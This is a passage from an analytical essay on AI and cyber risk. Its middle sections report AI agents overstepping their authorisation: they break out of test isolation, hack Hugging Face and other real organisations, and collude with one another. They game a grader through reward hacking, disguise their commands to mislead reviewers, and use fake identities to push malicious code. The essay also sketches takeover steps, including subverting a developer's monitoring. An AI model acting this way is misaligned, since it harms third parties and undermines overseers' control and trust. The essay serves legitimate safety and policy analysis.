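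Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that recovery would fail. Connections between countries also help with recovery, because one region can send spare equipment, staff and medicine to another.

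Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to monitor the harms and simulate how they interact. That is reasonable, but she leaves finding the thresholds at which collapse would begin to later work. Until they are known, we cannot use her hypothesis to judge whether another decade of ransomware would bring the world meaningfully closer to collapse.

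The record of hacking so far fits Gooen's view better. Hospitals and companies have recovered from attacks, which have caused no apparent lasting decline across whole countries. But this record only partly tests the accumulative view, which concerns several kinds of harm affecting a society together.

Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, describes a useful middle category of "risk factors", which would not end humanity themselves but could make people much more susceptible to something that would. Ordinary hacking is probably a risk factor, but so are recessions, corruption and bad government. The accumulative argument therefore gives a reason to reduce hacking without making it a special case.

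The two types of risk also need different kinds of oversight. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear arms control. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. A regulator could use both, since central control of a few developers would not reveal that a country's hospitals, banks and courts were all becoming more fragile.

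### Why permanence matters to some people and not others

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is greater. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because extinction would also prevent the future that the survivors could have had.

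Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lived for about 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today. By this calculation, cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives.

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors recovering. If 1% of people survived but never rebuilt civilisation, the loss would be much closer to that of extinction. So someone who cares greatly about future generations would want to know whether a collapse caused by hacking could be permanent.

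Someone who gives priority to existential risks still has reason to consider hacking, even though its harms are usually recoverable. By Bostrom's arithmetic, cutting the chance of extinction by even 1 in 100 million would outweigh every death that researchers have linked to ransomware. If restricting a model raised the chance by the same amount, perhaps by leaving defenders without good tools, that would be equally bad. Nobody can estimate the effect of a model release that precisely, so the arithmetic is little help in deciding whether to restrict it.

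Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whether the person already exists or will exist only if humanity survives, but some people reject this. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on a "person-affecting" view, which holds roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. If nobody exists to miss out on the future, the extra harm in the worse of Parfit's two wars may be closer to the deaths of the last 80 million people. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are also less likely to treat extinction as a great loss.

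Others accept that the far future matters but do not want governments to base policy on it. Most voters have not agreed to make large sacrifices for people who may live millions of years from now. Governments may not need to appeal to the far future, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify a lot of effort to prevent a disaster that could kill billions of people alive today. That analysis puts hacking and AI takeover on the same scale, according to their likelihood and the harm to people alive now.

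Even some people who take a long-term view reject a sharp distinction between existential risks and other harms. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb tells people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that making this the sole priority would be justified if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. In a shorter summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they add that this century's values, institutions and distribution of power could become permanent, so people could improve the long-term future by influencing them. By that reasoning, a hacking campaign that gave one country a lasting advantage could matter for centuries without being an existential catastrophe.

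*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects on moral grounds that Bostrom's system excludes genocide by definition, since a genocide targets one group rather than all of humanity. Bostrom never says that genocide is unimportant, and he accepts that morality has aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. The objection is stronger against people who use the category of existential risk to decide what deserves attention. A months-long blackout that killed a million people would be one of the worst disasters of the century, even if humanity's long-term prospects were unchanged.

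### How laws and company policies group the risks

Legislators and companies have mostly avoided these disputes by covering hacking and loss of control in the same rules, with thresholds far below extinction. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must contribute in one of several ways, which include giving expert-level help with a biological or other weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

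The oversight condition excludes most of the hacking done with AI so far. In the Vapor Panda campaign, for example, a human operator still directed the agents. The single-incident rule also leaves out the accumulative route, because a thousand attacks that each did $10 million of damage would total $10 billion without any of them reaching the threshold.

OpenAI sets a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The Lloyd's blackout scenario, at $243 billion, would qualify, but NotPetya, at around $10 billion, would fall well short. Under the policy, OpenAI tracks hacking alongside biological and chemical weapons and AI systems that improve themselves. To be tracked, a harm must be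 either immediate or impossible to remedy, so a sudden attack can qualify even if its victims later recover.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It sets no threshold for deaths or damage, and leaves developers to define their own tiers of acceptable risk. It also lists features that help to make a risk "systemic", including harm that sets off other harms and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse. The code can therefore accommodate Kasirzadeh's concern better than SB 53 can.

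*Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that governments require developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could worsen the other three. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but its own wording, "significant death, injury, or damage", gives no figures.

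Anthropic grouped these risks because it considers the harm severe, "difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. Being difficult to reverse is a much weaker condition than being permanent, and a months-long blackout would easily meet it. None of the four documents requires the harm to be permanent. Grouping the risks still makes sense for testing and reporting, because the same companies build the models and can often use the same staff to examine them.

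Anthropic distinguishes more between the risks in the second half of its framework. There it asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the ability to launch them comes from. The framework has no similar programme for recovering from a loss of control, and a successful AI takeover might leave nobody able to run one.

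## Hacking ability as a warning of loss of control and as a means to it

These laws and policies list hacking and loss of control as separate dangers, but hacking may also be an early sign that people are losing control of AI systems, or a way they lose it. People who make this connection often combine three claims. The first is that a model that hacks well can probably carry out other long, difficult tasks on its own. The second is that a model that attacks systems without permission does not reliably follow its instructions. The third is that an AI system acting against its operators could use hacking to escape, copy itself, or get money and computing power.

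The claim that hacking ability warns of loss of control and the claim that it is a means to it need separate evidence. An expert hacking model might attack only the targets its users choose, while a less skilled one might break into systems it should leave alone just by guessing a password.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is relevant to all three claims. On 7 July OpenAI began a new round of tests with ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and each had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. To measure their full ability, it left off many of the safeguards it applies to public models.

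Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. Some found that they could use the internal server that supplied their software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

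Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

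The agents got in with login details that they found exposed on the internet, then used zero-days to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. They gained administrator control of several groups of servers and took some private data. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. A security alert the same day led OpenAI to discover them.

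OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents wanted the answers to the test, but within hours of making contact they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check their records and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first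 day and received full marks without the attack.

### What the attack shows about general ability

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to do this should not have surprised anyone who had followed the benchmarks. But those benchmarks tested hacking, so they were better at predicting further hacking than at predicting whether a model could run a business or a research project on its own.

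Developers can also change hacking skill separately from other skills, at least to some extent. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and Tencent reduced the hacking functions of Hy4. A high hacking score may therefore partly reflect targeted training, and a model with a low score may still be able to act alone.

The attack is better evidence of general ability than a benchmark score because much of what the agents did was not hacking. They divided up the work and set up mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Coordinating agents recruited others that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things no single agent of similar ability could have done, even with much more time.

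The agents also made some poor decisions. They confidently predicted when their machines would restart, and were wrong. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. Hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. They were persistent and technically skilled, but bad at questioning the assumption behind the whole project.

### Whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules

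Better information can keep a model from attacking the wrong target by mistake. It is more serious if a model recognizes that a target is off limits and attacks anyway, because clearer instructions might not stop it.

The Hugging Face agents mostly knew that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Others asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but few changed course. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was building up, more than 90% joined in. In one exception to this lack of restraint, an agent that considered emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the others for consent, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the email was never sent. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human.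 They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

The agents also interfered with the records of their own behaviour. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. The examples the investigators found were small tests meant to deceive the automated grader rather than people, but people investigating an incident rely on the same records.

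OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. Developers train models by rewarding successful answers, and a model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. During one training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common, and OpenAI says the training then reinforced them. If so, the agents were repeating, on a larger scale, behaviour that had been rewarded in training.

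The independent investigation had important limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. OpenAI's terms also kept them from examining whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full inquiry should examine that, according to The Decoder.

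### Other attacks during tests

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left them with internet access. The models mostly used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

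The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, and it carried on each time. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on a public site. It first reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used stolen login details to get further into a security company's network.
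- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It then concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic takes some comfort from the fact that the newest model behaved best, but it warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

AISI found more attacks in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

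In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Another agent left instructions and accounts on the internet that later agents found and used, so the cooperation at OpenAI was not unique.

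GPT-6 Astra has behaved in a similar way in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's own report on the model describes independent tests in which it created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks. (A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install.)

This seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both findings could be accurate, because the tests differed and a model may learn to stay within the kind of boundary its developer checks but not others. A model that is better at hacking can also do more damage each time it breaks the rules, so GPT-6 Astra could misbehave less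 often than GPT-5.6 Sol and still be more dangerous.

### Bad tests or a predicted failure

Some people think these incidents show more about careless testing than about AI. Anthropic calls its own three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's inquiry told Fortune that the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

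The test conditions mattered a great deal. AISI had misconfigured some tasks, so agents believed they could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI points out that AISI's prompt named several systems as off limits but did not explain what the agents could do with the internet. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

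This explanation works best for Mythos 5's software package, which the model published after convincing itself that its environment wasn't real. It works less well for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real, and for the Hugging Face agents, which knew they had no permission. At AISI, some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A badly designed test may give a model a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but so will ordinary work, where impossible deadlines and unprotected passwords are common.

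Safety researchers also predicted that an AI system could be dangerous without being malicious. If it pursued a narrow goal, it would seek access, information and resources, because these help with almost any goal, and it would treat rules as obstacles. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. At Hugging Face, some agents set aside their own tasks and collected login details that might be useful to the group later. OpenAI itself concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

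However, the incidents are weak evidence about whether anyone has built a system that hides its aims. The agents were trying to pass a test, and one of the main organisers stopped pursuing the attack on Hugging Face when it no longer seemed likely to help. There is little sign that agents tried to deceive people over a long period or had plans that extended beyond the test.

### From a breach to a takeover

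Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities might be able to overpower people if there were a lot of them. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The traditional argument instead imagines a superintelligence that can hack software all over the world, manipulate people, make vast sums of money and design new weapons.

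If those copies worked together against humanity, they could make or steal money, recruit human allies, and set up sites with their own computers that governments could not easily shut down. Hacking would be one way to get the money and the computers, and it would also help the copies blackmail people and watch for attempts to stop them.

The argument depends on the copies cooperating with one another rather than with the people in charge. This was speculative in 2022. The Hugging Face attack makes it more plausible, because agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other and worked together, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks. But their shared aim was to beat a grader, which is very different from aiming to overthrow governments.

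An AI system that had broken into a company would still be many steps away from controlling the world. The table lists the main steps and how far the incidents of 2026 went.

| Step | Progress in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Get out of the test environment | OpenAI's agents did; for Anthropic's and AISI's, the internet was already open |
| Break into other organisations | OpenAI's agents and three Claude models did |
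| Copy its weights to computers it controls | no sign of this, though OpenAI's agents controlled a research cluster |
| Pay for computing power | Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number and failed |
| Keep running once people notice | Hugging Face cut off the agents, and OpenAI and AISI stopped their tests |
| Grow or improve faster than defenders respond | no |
| Gain physical power through weapons, machines or human allies | no; an agent at AISI could not even persuade one software maintainer |
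| Keep that power permanently | no |

If each of the last six steps had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, all six would succeed less than 2% of the time. These odds are invented, and the steps are not independent, because a system clever enough to steal its own weights and pay for its own computers would probably be good at avoiding detection too. But a single very difficult step, such as finding enough specialised hardware to run a large model without anyone noticing, could stop the whole process.

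An AI system might also avoid some of these steps by staying on its developer's computers. If it took over the developer's monitoring software, the company would unknowingly keep paying for the system's electricity and hardware. The system could then influence how the company trained later models. OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster, which is the kind of access such a plan would need. They don't seem to have had such a plan, but a company can't rely on that always being the case.

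Hacking ability matters most for the early steps and for this internal route. In the later steps, an AI system would also need money, allies and physical force, and people would have many opportunities to interfere. A breach is therefore a reason to strengthen control of AI systems, but it is far from proof that a takeover is near.

### A state that uses AI to dominate others

A government could use AI hacking to gain lasting power over other countries even if the AI did exactly what it was told. Gooen allowed for this as an exception to his view that human hackers pose no existential threat. The AI would not need to escape, and the government would supply the money, computers and weapons.

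It also has difficult steps. The government would need to gain access to its rivals' military and communications systems and keep that access hidden until it was ready to attack, as Volt Typhoon hid its access to American networks for years. It would have to prevent retaliation, including with nuclear weapons, and then stop its rivals from rebuilding. A cyberattack that disabled an army for a month would not give the attacker permanent control unless it used that month to win a war.

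Hacking other countries' AI developers may be a more plausible path to lasting dominance. A state that stole its rivals' best models and sabotaged their training could extend its lead in AI and use that lead to gain other advantages.

We can learn little about this danger from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, because it does not depend on models disobeying. Training a model to follow its operators' instructions more closely would make it a more reliable weapon for a government that wanted one. Protection would require limits on what governments may order and security strong enough to keep foreign spies away from the weights. Limits on public access would not stop a government that could build its own models or order a domestic company to hand one over.

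### Why restricting public release would not have prevented the incidents

The Hugging Face attack happened inside a company's own testing programme, and the public could not use the model mainly responsible. Anthropic's cases also happened in tests, and one involved a model it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public, but the versions that misbehaved had their hacking filters off. The lesson, which AISI also draws, is that harm can come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models.

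The public versions would probably have been safer. Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's production guardrails would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Developers remove these protections in tests because they need to know what a model can do before deciding who may use it. So a model may be at its most dangerous before anyone has decided whether to release it.

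A company that withholds a model but keeps using it internally reduces the risk of misuse by criminals without removing the risk of losing control of the model. OpenAI estimates that if it had run its existing monitors on the agents' reasoning, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitors that can block an agent during a test. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover this earlier training and testing.

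Release still affects how often such accidents happen and who has to deal with them. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only in July, when it looked for such incidents. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact had noticed anything. If a model with similar abilities and tendencies were available as open weights, many more people would run it without filters, and most would have no security team monitoring it. The danger of unauthorised hacking is therefore first a reason for controls on internal testing, and then for caution about open weights.

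## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

Even if a model does help attackers, defenders can use it too. The second premise of the argument for restriction is that attackers would do more harm with the model than defenders could prevent with it. Whether this is true depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier once many people have it. The balance can shift as both sides get better tools.

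### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare investing in defense to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so building the other half more than doubles the wall's value.

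They apply the same reasoning to zero-days. Suppose a system has N flaws, attackers search hard enough to find A of them, and defenders search hard enough to find D. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of flaws that attackers know about and defenders have missed is:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call "offensive-then-defensive scaling". If there are 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100 at random, attackers end up on average with 90 zero-days, or flaws that defenders haven't found. That number rises to 250 if each side finds 500, falls back to 90 if each finds 900, and reaches zero when defenders find everything. Extra searching mostly helps attackers at first because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but eventually defenders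 have found nearly everything that attackers could find.

So a model that helps both sides equally can still change who benefits. If attackers always found half as many flaws as defenders, the peak would fall from 250 to 125, but it would still come when defenders had found half the flaws.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so it is hard to tell which side of the peak we are on. Even in heavily audited software, a search that finds few flaws doesn't show that few remain. Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl in May 2026, but in October curl's maintainers brought a release forward to fix 22, according to lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

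The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, and suggested that automated tools might increase this overlap. Some evidence now supports that suggestion. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where AI tools found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, each flaw defenders fix is more likely to be one attackers would have used.

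The formula also leaves out the time it takes to fix a flaw after defenders find it. Attackers can still exploit the flaw until someone writes a patch and every user installs it. Most of the disagreement about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is over how long that takes.

### The case for defenders

Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that wide access favours defenders, because defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI. They also control the software, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it.

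Testing before release is the strongest of these advantages, because users never have to patch a flaw that the developer fixed before shipping. Mozilla used Mythos Preview this way on Firefox. Anthropic agrees that such models will eventually make software much more secure, but worries mainly about the period before then.

Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain. He says a skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds little to what such a team can achieve. Defenders are losing, so they have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly. He points out that models have been able to write deceptive emails for several years, and this has not transformed crime.

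Saxe's point about skilled teams doesn't answer most supporters of restriction, who worry more about other attackers. Their argument is that a capable model packs years of expertise into something anyone can use, so more people can carry out sophisticated attacks. Restrictions won't stop a determined state, but they may reduce the number of other attackers. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and chief information security officer of the start-up AISLE, sets out this argument in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* before arguing against it.

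Baloo objects that attack and defence require the same abilities. Defenders can't judge how urgent a flaw is without knowing what an attacker could do with it. Defenders are also short of time, staff and tools and have to go through procurement, and she thinks policymakers wrongly assume the two sides start from similar positions. Large companies can hire people to make up for a model they can't use, but small firms and public bodies often can't.

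Saxe and Baloo think restrictions mostly limit people who obey them. Saxe expects attackers to use open models with the safeguards removed rather than closed models, whose developers can monitor and ban users. The evidence is mixed. Vapor Panda did mostly use DeepSeek, but the hacker in Addis Ababa relied on Claude and GPT-5.2. Attackers will use closed models if the safeguards are weak enough.

Like Anthropic, Baloo expects defenders to gain more in the end, though she thinks attackers have the momentum now. But she opposes gating, and she and Anthropic disagree about whether restrictions during the transition would slow attackers more than defenders.

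### Encryption controls in the 1990s

Baloo compares restrictions on AI to American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she says mainly delayed defenders. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so companies generally had to limit the web browsers they sold abroad to short, weak 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days using ordinary research computers.

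The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. The government relaxed most of the rules in 2000, but a lot of software still supported the weak keys. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use them.

This history supports Baloo's claim that a security restriction can hurt ordinary users for years. But encryption is mainly a defensive tool, which the government restricted so it could read foreign messages, while a model that writes exploits helps attackers directly. PGP was also small enough to print in a book, whereas the largest models need expensive hardware, and a developer can keep a closed model on its own servers. The encryption history is therefore better evidence against weakening defenders' tools than against restricting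 who can write exploits.

### Why attackers may gain more at first

Attackers need only one exploitable flaw, and they can find one by studying a patch that some users have not installed. Google reported on 17 November 2026 that attackers had automated this work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google's researchers found an exposed server running a system they call exploit_agent. The system uses several language models to compare website software before and after each security fix. It then writes an exploit and attacks sites that have not installed the fix, without human approval. Google had not previously seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved.

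Known flaws are easier for AI to exploit because it has less code to read. To find a zero-day, a model may have to search a whole program, but a patch points it to the few relevant lines. Defenders who install updates late are therefore most at risk, since a patch "only protects you once you've installed it", as Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*.

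Administrators have good reasons to install updates slowly. Hackaday reported that Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, or more than 450 a month, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Organisations usually test updates first because a faulty one can do damage. One of Microsoft's April updates could make some Windows servers restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

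Some machines never get the update. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) mentions connected devices that stay in use for 20 years, and a warning from the security company SonicWall that customers should immediately replace an old generation of its firewalls. Criminals still attack old systems. Hackaday reported that in November 2026 a hacker who had tampered with scripts on websites including the BBC's and CNN's sent some visitors to attack kits designed for iPhone software from 2018 to 2023.

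The people who write the patches are also overloaded. Stenberg used to complain about worthless AI-written bug reports, but in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) he describes the reports he has received since about March 2026 as "high quality chaos". Better reports are more useful, but a report of a real flaw takes more work than one he can dismiss.

However, attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers publish. Hackaday reported in November that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had grown by roughly 95,000 entries in 2026. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had added only about 200 flaws to its list of those known to have been used by attackers. Garrity said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year, even though reported flaws had risen sharply. Defenders can therefore prioritise, and a large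 backlog is less dangerous than it looks.

But the CISA list includes only attacks that someone noticed. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a zero-day in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual computers, for more than two months before a fix came out. The list also counts flaws rather than victims, so it would not change if AI helped attackers use the same 200 flaws against many more organisations. Garrity's data cover only the first half of 2026, before Vapor Panda's campaign and Google's discovery.

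### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether giving defenders a head start works. Anthropic reported that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by 22 May 2026. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed.

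By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The patched share had doubled since May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458.

Some of those 4,458 are probably not real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic in early November and examined 34 of them. Of those 34, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers have also had little time to produce patches for recent reports.

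Garrity is more pessimistic. He found 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger in November, only 15 more than in September. But the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger may be behind, because Anthropic had previously updated it only in occasional batches. The dashboard counts patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them.

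Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is mainly because a company can assign its own engineers, while open-source projects depend on volunteers who have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw.

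Opus 4.7 was already available to the public, which shows that defenders benefit from wide access, but also that they can fix a great deal without the most dangerous model. Glasswing's experience with open-source software suggests that a better tool for finding flaws would help volunteers less than having more people to write patches.

AI may speed up patching too. Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished checking them. Customers would get fixes sooner, at the risk of more updates that break things.

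### An example with 1,000 flaws

A simple model shows how search and patching speeds interact. Suppose a system starts with 1,000 flaws that nobody knows about, and no new ones appear. Each month attackers find a fixed share of the flaws they have not yet found, and defenders independently do the same. Defenders write a patch for every flaw they find, and all users have installed it after a fixed delay. A flaw is exposed if attackers know about it and users have not installed the patch:

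exposed flaws = 1,000 × share attackers have found × share without an installed patch

The rates in the table are invented. AI makes each side's search five times faster.

| Who has AI | Found per month by attackers / defenders | Patching delay | Exposed after 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | 2% / 4% | 3 months | 59 | 101 | 149 | 163 |
| both sides | 10% / 20% | 3 months | 271 | 240 | 96 | 8 |
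| both sides | 10% / 20% | 1 month | 173 | 154 | 62 | 5 |
| both sides | 10% / 20% | 1 year | 271 | 469 | 718 | 63 |
| attackers only | 10% / 4% | 3 months | 271 | 415 | 497 | 390 |
| defenders only | 2% / 20% | 3 months | 59 | 58 | 29 | 4 |

For example, suppose both sides have AI and patching takes three months. After six months, attackers have found 47% of the flaws. Users have installed patches only for the flaws defenders found in the first three months, so 51% remain unpatched. About 240 flaws are then exposed, meaning attackers have found them and users haven't patched them.

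Giving AI to both attackers and defenders makes security much worse at first and much better later. With a three-month patching delay, more flaws are exposed than without AI for roughly the first ten months, and fewer after that. If patching takes a year, 718 flaws are exposed at the end of that year, even though defenders still search twice as fast as attackers. Owners of old devices that never get updates would be even worse off, because attackers would keep finding flaws that nobody fixed.

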